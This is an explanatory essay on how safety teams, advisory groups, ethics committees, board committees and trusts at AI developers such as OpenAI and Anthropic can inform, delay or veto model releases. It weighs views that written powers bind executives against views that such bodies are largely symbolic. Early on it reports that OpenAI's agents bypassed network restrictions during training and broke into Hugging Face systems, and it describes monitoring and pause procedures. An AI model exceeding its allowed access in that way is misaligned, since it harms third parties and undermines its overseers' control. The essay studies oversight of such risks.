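# Formal voice and executive control: how much say safety teams, advisory boards and ethics committees have inside AI developers

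## Who decides on a model release, and who may object

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train AI models and offer them to the public, businesses and governments. Their newest models can write software and find security holes in other people's software, and the companies treat help with cyberattacks or biological weapons as a serious danger. So before releasing a model to people outside the company, a developer tests it and various bodies review the results. Some of these bodies are made up of employees, others of directors or outsiders. Most can only advise, but a few can delay or overturn a release. The chief executive usually decides whether to release the model, and also controls the budgets and jobs of many of the people who might object.

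Ordinary company structure explains part of this. Shareholders elect a board of directors, the board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive hires everybody else, directly or through managers. An employee who opposes a release is therefore opposing their own employer. A director has a stronger formal position, but an outside director learns most of what they know about a model from the executives they supervise.

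### From training to release

METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, offers developers a free template for a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs and who decides. The template first covers identifying and analysing risks, then deciding which to accept, and then safeguards, reports on each model and the division of responsibility. Developers' own rules differ in detail, but a new model goes through a similar sequence.

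Testing begins while a model is still being trained. OpenAI's process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from sealed test environments to practical work by employees, and another before it goes to the public. The early stages matter because a model can do harm before its release. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer independently) bypassed network restrictions during training and testing, and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount the episode and describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then, someone has already chosen which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

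Staff may have a limited power to stop work at this stage. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors at OpenAI pass any likely breach of a critical security boundary to the safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This power to interrupt what a model is doing does not amount to a say over whether the company releases the model.

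Before release, the safety team runs a fuller set of tests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the team first runs automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous ability, such as how well the model can explain the stages of making a biological weapon. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker may get around the refusals. If the results are unclear, experts may try to draw out the ability by hand or run laboratory studies.

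Outsiders also test models, but generally only if the developer invites them. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they get access to models, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on what each assessment needs. However, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" outside expertise.

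Next, a group of senior staff reviews the results. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, for example by giving a person with basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon. If it has, the group judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough. It may recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks, so the group is expected to give some weight to the launch in its safety review.

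The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides whether to accept the risk that remains after the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot delay a release by failing to finish its review. At Anthropic the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and in November OpenAI wrote only that it "may" take its safety determinations to the advisory group. That sounds like a looser role than the group had in 2025, although a public summary is weak evidence of what the new rules contain.

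The board oversees the chief executive, and at OpenAI it may reverse a release decision or order a different course. How useful this power is depends on when the board learns of the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer normally share a report on the risks of the company's models with the board, and with the trust that elects directors, only after approving it. After a release, a board can still order the company to switch a model off, but that does not undo what users have already done with it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot recall the copies.

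### The kinds of body

A safety team consists of employees whose job is to find and reduce the risks of the company's models. Management hires them, pays them and chooses their head, who reports to an executive. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the work under its framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Management also decides whether to keep the team. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains.

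An internal review group brings together senior employees from several departments to judge the evidence the safety team has gathered. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its advisory group for one-year terms, which it may renew, and receives the group's recommendations. Members who want another term have some reason to avoid causing trouble, though it is hard to know from outside how much this influences them.

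Ethics committees consider wider questions, such as privacy, fairness or whether to sell to the military. Their members may be employees, outsiders or both. Management usually appoints them, pays the costs and receives the advice. The name comes from hospitals and universities, where an ethics committee can generally block a study, but a company's committee has only the powers the company gives it.

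An advisory board, or advisory council, is a group, usually of outsiders, that gives advice that management may reject. Management picks the members, pays any fees and receives the advice. Some companies also retain individual experts on similar terms. When OpenAI set up a safety committee in May 2024, it said it would consult the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin (OpenAI, 2024).

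That was a different kind of committee, a board committee, which is a group of directors to whom the board has delegated powers. The board appoints the members, the company pays their fees and the committee reports to the full board, so on paper it stands above management. This separation can be less clear when an executive is a member. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee at first included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and could only make recommendations to the full board. Less than four months later, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced an independent committee whose listed members did not include him, and gave it authority, along with the full board, to delay a release.

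The last kind is a trust outside the chain of management. It influences the company by electing some of the directors, who supervise the chief executive. The main example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees elect their successors.

The company ultimately funds nearly all of this, but who can cut off the money varies. A chief executive acting alone can shrink a safety team or let an advisory board lapse, but needs the board of directors to get rid of a board committee. OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for resourcing the work under its framework.

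### A scale of powers

The weakest power is the right to be informed, which gives employees no say in the decision. OpenAI lets employees ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees.

A body with a right to be consulted must get the chance to give its opinion before a decision is made, while one with a right to publish can share its opinion outside the company. Apollo Research has a limited right to publish under its agreement with OpenAI. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot repeat what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses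 to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

The right to delay holds up a release until the developer has met some condition, so much of its strength depends on who judges whether the condition has been met. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but did not say who decides when it has. The power is close to a veto, the power to refuse outright or to reverse a decision, if the committee decides, and closer to a request for more time if management does. The strongest power is to appoint or remove executives, because whoever holds it can replace the person who makes all the later decisions.

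Rosenbacke and colleagues set the threshold for control on this scale between the power to publish and the power to delay. Control requires people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop it in time to help, and be held accountable if they don't. Warning, auditing and publishing do not count as control. They write that outsiders at most laboratories can do these things but cannot stop anything. The distinction is useful, but it may understate the effect of publishing, since a company that expects a damaging report has a reason to fix the problem first.

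Roughly, the bodies fall on the scale as follows.

| Kind of body | Strongest power it usually has | What some companies add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | To be consulted | To delay a training run or test |
| Internal review group | To be consulted | Little: it can ask for more tests, but management need not wait |
| Ethics committee | To be consulted | To veto particular projects |
| Advisory board | To be consulted | To publish its advice |
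| Board committee | To be informed and consulted | To delay a release |
| Trust that elects directors | To appoint directors, who appoint the chief executive | To veto in cases that the rules name |

A trust may have the power to choose directors and still learn of a risky decision only after it has been made. Anthropic has narrowed that gap somewhat. Since April 2026 it has had a formal duty to brief its trust regularly, and the trust may call for an outside review of a risk report. The trust and the board must also both approve a report in advance when the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with the risks that other companies' models already pose. Electing directors may eventually change who runs the company, but it has little effect on an imminent release.

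### Voice, authority and influence

A place on the scale describes what the rules allow, which may be quite different from what happens. Formal voice is a recognised right to be informed, consulted or heard before a decision, without the right to make it. Formal authority is the written right to make, delay or reverse the decision. Real influence is how much a person or body actually changes what the company decides, regardless of the rules.

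In a hypothetical case, a developer's rules require management to consult an ethics committee before every release. The committee receives the file on a new voice model on Thursday evening, with the launch planned for Monday. It finds that the model can imitate a stranger from a ten-second recording and advises the company to wait until it can detect such imitations. The chief executive reads the advice but launches on Monday anyway, because customers have signed contracts and the advertising has gone out. Everyone has followed the rules, but the committee's formal voice gave it no real influence over the release.

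The same chief executive also takes advice from a retired researcher who once taught half of the engineering staff. She has no post at the company, and no rule requires anyone to consult her. Before the next launch, she tells the chief executive by phone that the test for dangerous chemistry is faulty and that she would not trust the result. The launch slips by three weeks while the safety team fixes the test. She has influence but no formal authority, and she will lose that influence if a new chief executive stops calling her.

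Comparing the two by the company's rulebook would rank them in the wrong order. Counting how often each body has stopped something is a better check, though still imperfect. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as an unproven claim, and they give more weight to the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. That seems right, but managers who expect a refusal may never propose the plan, so a veto that works well can produce very few recorded refusals or changed decisions.

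People who study these bodies disagree about how much they matter. Some hold that written powers bind executives, so a committee with a right to delay a release makes a real difference. Others see the bodies as mostly symbolic, an example of decoupling, in which an organisation's official policies are separate from its daily practice. A third view, drawing on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, is that influence depends on the resources people hold, such as money, expertise, connections and prestige. The three views differ on what the bodies have actually stopped, who holds the information, who controls jobs and dissent, and whether outside obligations change the balance of power.

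## The view that written powers can bind executives

Companies usually make promises about safety long before they have to keep them. While a company is drafting its safety framework, no launch depends on the wording. A year later it may have a finished model, a competitor about to release something similar and customers who expect delivery by a certain date. Its chief executive then has strong reasons to interpret the evidence in favor of launching. People who trust in institutional design therefore want to settle the hard questions while the framework is being drafted, and to give someone other than the chief executive the power to enforce the answers.

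The argument assumes only that executives judge their own work leniently when they are in a hurry, not that they are dishonest. If a committee has formal authority to delay a release, rather than only to advise, the chief executive has to persuade the committee instead of the reverse. With that authority, the committee in the earlier example, which received the file on a voice model on Thursday, could have stopped the model from going on sale on Monday. Written powers also give an employee with a worrying test result a known place to take it. And a chief executive who overrides a veto has broken a rule that a director or a court may be able to enforce, whereas ignoring advice breaks no rule.

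OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 suggests that the people involved took written powers seriously. OpenAI at first proposed to end its controlling nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed for a different plan. Jennings's office spent about a year on its review and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. The office sought a fair price for the nonprofit, but it also bargained over who would control safety decisions. Neither side had much reason to bargain over the safety clauses if it expected them to have no effect.

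### Designing a body that can refuse

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, laid some of the groundwork for this view by setting out five choices for a company: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and what resources it gets. A weak choice on one point can undo a strong choice on another. A board with binding votes but no staff, for example, has to rely on management for the facts. If it is well staffed but can only advise, it can establish the facts but cannot stop a launch.

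Schuett made a related proposal the same year in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's own controls work, and they report to the board of directors instead of the managers they check. Schuett argued that they could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to approach. He also warned that senior managers can capture the auditors, who remain on the company's payroll.

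Rosenbacke and colleagues go further in *Who Can Say No?*. They argue that somebody must be able to detect a problem, challenge the decision, stop it in time and also reverse it. They compare the power to stop to a rocket launch, where each station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown without anyone having to win an argument.

They want developers to show publicly that they meet this standard, and their requirements are hard to satisfy with a statement of good intentions. A company has to name the person responsible for the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, publish a number that outsiders can measure, and show that somebody has used or tested the power to stop. If nobody has, the company should say so. Challenges have to come before the decision, from people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. The company then records whether managers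 accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge.

Rosenbacke and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is an independent supervisor inside each developer, paid from a fund that all participating companies contribute to. The chief executive could not dismiss the supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could also halt actions on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a set amount of computing power or releasing a model above a set level of capability. A contract could establish this arrangement at first, but they think only a law would make it last, because a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract or move the work elsewhere.

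A stop also has to come in time. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that each developer publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. A growing gap would suggest that the checkers were falling behind, though it would not prove that a model was unsafe.

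The evidence for this design is mostly analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms, from juries to product recalls, and call them "principles, not proof". Perhaps the most useful precedent is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination, before the United States had a central bank. It shows that competitors can agree to a check before any law requires one. But the paper also cites Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 even though the Swiss supervisor had broad powers and had worried about the bank for years. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies adopting it.

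### Who decides under the companies' own rules

The companies' published rules differ a good deal in how clearly they assign release decisions. The table below shows who has formal authority over a release. The rows for Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) are based on the 2025 rules that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined. Developers revise these rules often, so those four rows may be out of date by late 2026.

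| Company and rules | Who recommends | Who decides | Who may reverse or halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: framework of April 2025, agreements of October 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board of directors; Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic: policy of 2026 | No standing advisory group in the 2025 version | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve if the case rests largely on other companies' risks | The board, under its general power over management |
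| Google DeepMind: version 3.0 | Not named | An "appropriate governance function" | Little or no board role described |
| Microsoft: 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Designated senior executives | Little or no board role described |
| Meta: 2025 | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Little or no board role described |
| xAI: August 2025 | Not named | Not clearly assigned | Little or no board role described |

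OpenAI has the most developed chain. Its advisory group has some authority of its own early in the process, because it approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm and which OpenAI uses to set its danger thresholds. But the group can only advise on the release itself.

The Safety and Security Committee comes closer to passing Rosenbacke and colleagues' test. It can challenge a launch and stop it, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally requested a delay twice. It is probably weakest at detecting problems. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it said that company leadership would brief the members on safety tests for major releases and that the committee would meet the safety teams regularly. The meetings give the committee a second way to learn of a problem, but both ways depend on employees of the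 company it oversees.

Anthropic relies more on one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version of its policy, the officer approved training and release decisions and checked that the safety work had enough resources. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or to challenge the people making them. An officer who has already approved a launch is badly placed to object to it. Anthropic partly addressed this problem by letting staff report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously and committing to a route for taking complaints about the officer to the board.

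Google DeepMind's rules have become less specific. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils that might review a model, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may well still meet, but outsiders can't check whether a power was used unless they know who held it.

### Scores for written rules

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure such differences by scoring the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which an earlier paper had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention it and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Vague wording such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm promise. One researcher first assessed the governance criteria, two others reviewed all the scores, and the team published its reasoning for each score.

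The governance criteria cover who owns a risk, who decides on a release, who may challenge the decision, who audits the process and whether the board has a committee for it. They also cover safety culture and openness to the public. The median company scored 20% on governance, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. The table shows some results for the six companies above.

| Company | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | External review | Board risk committee |
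|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their rules on whether a model may go ahead, but seven scored 10% or less for having a function that can challenge management. Seven also scored zero for internal audit, which Schuett had recommended two years earlier.

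Methods for improving these low scores already seem to exist. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would score 75%, and the gap between that figure and the median was larger for governance than for any other part of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted arrangements that banks and airlines have used for years. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, and Naver, a South Korean one, did well on several criteria, but Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies with less capable models find it easier to make promises that nobody is pressing them to keep.

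A score for a company's written rules does not measure whether the company follows them. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a document reporting the test results, although it had committed to sharing them. A score can also be too low, because a company with careful internal practices may publish little about them. The scores also do not measure how well a process works, so a company can get credit for hiring an outside auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to find problems.

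The more serious problem for the argument about written powers is that a body can score well without having any authority. OpenAI got 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, the highest score for an advisory committee, although the group cannot delay a release. Anthropic got 75% on external review for checks on whether it had followed its procedures, not on whether those procedures reduced the risk. The scores also depend on how the researchers chose and weighted the criteria. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, which came second on governance with 38%. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the team had scored. The study is still useful for finding which powers a company has not written down.

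### Rules that management can rewrite

The main objection to relying on written powers is that management can rewrite its own rules. It can do so just when a rule starts to constrain it, which is the situation early promises are supposed to guard against.

Recent revisions give this objection considerable support. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under its April 2025 revision, OpenAI may release a model rated High, the lower of its two danger levels, once it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify a release by comparing the extra risk with the risk competitors' models already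 pose. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, though it explained its reasons at length.

Revising a safety policy can improve it. Some safety experts welcomed OpenAI's clearer categories in 2025, and a company that finds it chose a threshold badly ought to change it. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may change its public wording without changing its practice. They object that xAI and Google DeepMind did not clearly justify their revisions, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or found the old rules inconvenient.

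OpenAI's rule for its higher danger level, Critical, is a good test of the objection. A model with Critical cyber capability can, for example, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework sets no safeguard standard for that level. Instead, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified one. In August 2026 the company's new model, Astra, came close to the threshold, and OpenAI announced it would revise the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%, so the changes did more than loosen the rules.

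OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, then rated Astra as Critical and described the safeguards the company would use, still citing the framework of April 2025. Later that month, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has criticised the restructuring, noted that the promised revision had not appeared. The group also objected that OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August and was working out protections as it needed them, instead of applying a standard it had set in advance.

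OpenAI can reply that it slowed its training while it prepared the safeguards, which is more than it would have had to do without a framework. But the rule required a halt only until OpenAI had specified what was safe enough, so OpenAI itself decided when it could resume.

Defenders of written powers can accept much of this and still argue that some rules bind executives, because rules differ in who must agree to change them. A chief executive may be able to rewrite an internal procedure in an afternoon. In 2024, however, OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee would approve its safety framework, and at Anthropic the board approves the policy and consults the trust about changes. Company charters, contracts and directors' legal duties are even harder to change. OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware use all three.

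Those agreements allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. Both have the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. The corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval to change that mission or to create other shares that vote on directors.

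The charter also requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because investors expected the revenue would breach a legal duty. That motive might be hard to prove, since the director could always describe the release as good for humanity, but the duty at least gives a cautious director a solid answer to colleagues who bring up the share price.

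The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, so the corporation cannot abolish it. The nonprofit and the corporation agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power to halt releases is the most direct answer to the objection about rewriting, because the committee can still refuse a model if management loosens a threshold in the safety framework.

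The agreement also addresses some of the practical weaknesses that Schuett and his co-authors had identified. Kolter, who chairs the committee, cannot sit on the corporation's board, but he may attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors get. The corporation must provide the staff and other resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The California Attorney General can take a dispute over the agreement to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, and no chief executive can rewrite it alone.

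But many of the nonprofit's powers last only as long as it holds its special shares, which its board may decide to give up. The agreement gives the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but no explicit veto over either. OpenAI did agree that the committee would keep its power to halt a release, so he could argue in court that removing that power broke the agreement.

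The overlap between the two boards is a more immediate problem. In September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so the corporation seeks the nonprofit's approval from largely the same people. Both states gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, but ten months after the restructuring the company had not named one. The group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members work part-time, had its own staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the right extends.

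Some critics doubt that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two delays that Kolter has described are some evidence against this, but it is hard to say how strong without knowing which models were delayed or why.

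Anthropic relies on a trust to protect its rules. When the company announced the trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to elect a growing share of the directors and eventually a majority. Executives cannot cancel that power by themselves, but Anthropic allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust therefore protects the rules better against executives than against stockholders.

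Making a rule enforceable can also tempt a company to promise less. California's law on advanced AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. OpenAI responded with its Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain calls a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The group says it omits the promise to stop development at the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. But OpenAI can change that framework more freely, because it did not write it to satisfy a regulator.

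## The view that formal bodies are mostly symbolic

Sceptics think that the gaps in companies' safety rules are deliberate, and that a company sets up an ethics committee or advisory board mainly to reassure outsiders such as journalists, legislators, customers and prospective employees. A body can do that just by existing, recruiting respected members and publishing principles, without the power to stop a release. Management has little reason to grant that power, because it could cost the company a great deal of money.

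A committee can be mostly symbolic even when everyone involved is sincere. The chief executive may believe in it, and its members may work hard and write good reports. But the launch date still depends on revenue, competitors and the product team's plans, and creating the committee changed none of these.

If the sceptics are right, we would expect companies to give safety bodies titles and meetings freely but be slow to give them vetoes, staff and information. We would also expect these bodies to win mostly when the change they want takes little money or effort, or when the company would have had to make it anyway. Stelling and colleagues' scores for written rules fit the first prediction, since powers to challenge management were much rarer than procedures for approving a model.

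However, this view can be too easy to defend, because a sceptic can dismiss any delay as one the company did not mind, including the two that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested. A fairer test is whether a body has ever refused something the company badly wanted when no regulators or journalists were pressing for a refusal.

### How decoupling works

The theory behind the view comes from the sociology of organisations. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the argument with a school. The principal introduces a formal policy to improve teaching, but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. If the school also plays down its measures of achievement,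 it is hard to tell whether the policy worked.

A hypothetical AI developer could go through the same process. Newspapers report that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, and legislators demand an explanation. The company responds to this outside pressure with a visible structure, an advisory council of doctors and ethicists. The council brings the company legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as a responsible business. The legislators move on to other matters and hospitals sign contracts. Meanwhile, the company's practice stays the same. The product team ships the next version on the date it had already chosen, because nobody changed its targets or gave the council a place in the release process.

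This separation of official policy from daily practice is called decoupling. It appeals to management because the company can meet outsiders' demands without slowing the work it thinks keeps it in business. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) point out in *Minimum Viable Ethics* that it can mislead insiders too. In a large company where departments know little about each other's work and nobody tracks results, employees may sincerely believe that the company has changed.

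Later work by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, on which Ali and colleagues draw, distinguishes two kinds of gap. In a gap between policy and practice, a company promises a safety test but does not run it. In a gap between means and ends, the company runs the test, but the result has little effect on what it releases or how much harm follows. Bromley and Powell think the second kind has become more common because outsiders who expect transparency tend to treat a missing test as a moral failure.

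They expect it especially where results are hard to measure and where employees are promoting a cause that began outside the organisation. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics fits this description well. Work on catastrophic risks probably does too, because a company can count the tests it has run but not the attacks its safeguards prevented.

Some survey evidence also supports this view. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The figure sounds worse than it is, because it would include an auditor who had only one recommendation ignored in a long career.

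Bromley and Powell also expect decoupling to have visible effects on the organisation. One is a unit that works to its own standards while everyone else carries on as before. Ali and colleagues found a hint of this when they contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Another effect is continual reform, because each structure that fails to change the results prompts a new one. The constant rewriting of safety frameworks slightly resembles this, though companies in such a young industry would often revise their rules anyway.

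### When structures stand in for compliance

With a law in place, a company that ignores its own committee could still face a court, but Lauren Edelman's work on American employment law suggests that this depends on how the law is worded. The laws against discrimination at work did not define discrimination precisely or list what employers had to do, so employers worked out their own interpretation and created structures that were largely ceremonial. According to Ahlawat and colleagues' summary, Edelman concluded that the companies' reading of the law undermined the law itself. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation points to its offices and procedures as proof that it obeys a law, whatever their results.

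The legal scholar Ari Waldman found a similar process in privacy law. The European Union's data protection law allows a company to process personal data if it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so, but does little to define the term, so the company's lawyers and compliance staff decide first what counts. Judges may at first only mention the company's privacy policy and review process. In later cases they treat these as relevant to whether the company complied, and eventually they may accept them as compliance, so that the company's own procedures help define its legal duty.

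AI developers may have similar discretion, because California's law holds them to frameworks they write themselves. Edelman and Waldman's work suggests that regulators would check that the committees and reports exist, which is much easier than checking whether these bodies and documents made a model safer.

Frimpong (2026) goes further in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, claiming that more regulation may leave organisations with less control over their AI systems. Organisations respond to new rules by adding committees, audits and compliance offices, and Frimpong describes four ways this could backfire. Authority may spread across so many departments that nobody is clearly responsible for a decision. Some of the new bodies may be symbolic, such as an advisory committee without a veto. Control may pass to outside suppliers of models and computing. And people with a duty to oversee a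 system, but no clear power to intervene, may hesitate in an emergency for fear of being held liable.

Frimpong turns the argument into six propositions and lists signs researchers could look for, including duplicated oversight and slow responses to incidents. He presents no data and offers the propositions as a starting point for research. The paper's examples come mainly from banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies, many of which depend on AI built by others. The point about suppliers therefore has little force for OpenAI or Anthropic, which build their own models. Scattered authority is a more plausible risk for them. A release at OpenAI can involve half a dozen bodies, but each has a fairly distinct formal role, and only evidence from an actual incident could show that the layers slowed anyone down.

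### Ethics washing and the value of a good name

Critics often call the result ethics washing, in which a company invents or exaggerates a commitment to ethics to protect its reputation. The term usually implies some insincerity, whereas decoupling can happen even when everyone in the company is sincere. Ethics washing is harder to prove than decoupling because outsiders would have to know what managers intended.

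One approach is to study what companies say. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. In 2024 the articles mentioned ethics 7 times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times. The vocabulary of ethics was more common in OpenAI's research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 that the team reviewed.

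Wilfley and colleagues connect this pattern with companies' tendency to prefer words such as "safety" and "trust" to the language of justice, which can be more disruptive. But the counts don't show how OpenAI makes decisions. The company may talk about safety because it thinks severe accidents and misuse are the most important problems. A company that rarely claims to be ethical is also an odd example of ethics washing, unless talking about "safety" now helps its reputation in the same way.

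Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), in *Economies of Virtue*, try to explain why a company would pay for ethics work that changes little. They treat ethics as a commodity that circulates between companies and universities. Companies offer grants, jobs and conference sponsorship, and in return researchers' reputations make the companies look responsible. Universities gain money and can show that their work affects industry. But ethics work keeps its value only while its effect on the business is limited. When a researcher's work threatens the way a company makes money, the researcher loses the job and the status. The paper's example is Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who said that Google fired her in 2020.

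The argument also applies to advisory boards, whose outside members lend the company prestige it could not easily create itself. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their own book grew out of a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars and that the topic appealed to them partly because it attracted funding. They also accept that industry money has paid for a good deal of independent research. They do not establish, however, that ethics work must stay harmless to keep its value. A company might also pay for it because it prevents expensive mistakes, and one prominent dismissal cannot show which motive is more common.

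### What ethics staff told interviewers

In four interview studies published between 2019 and 2024, researchers asked ethics staff across the technology industry whether their work changes anything. The staff worked on problems such as biased algorithms and harmful content, often at social media companies or firms that sell software to businesses. The studies therefore describe an older kind of job, and safety staff at today's leading AI developers may be in a stronger position.

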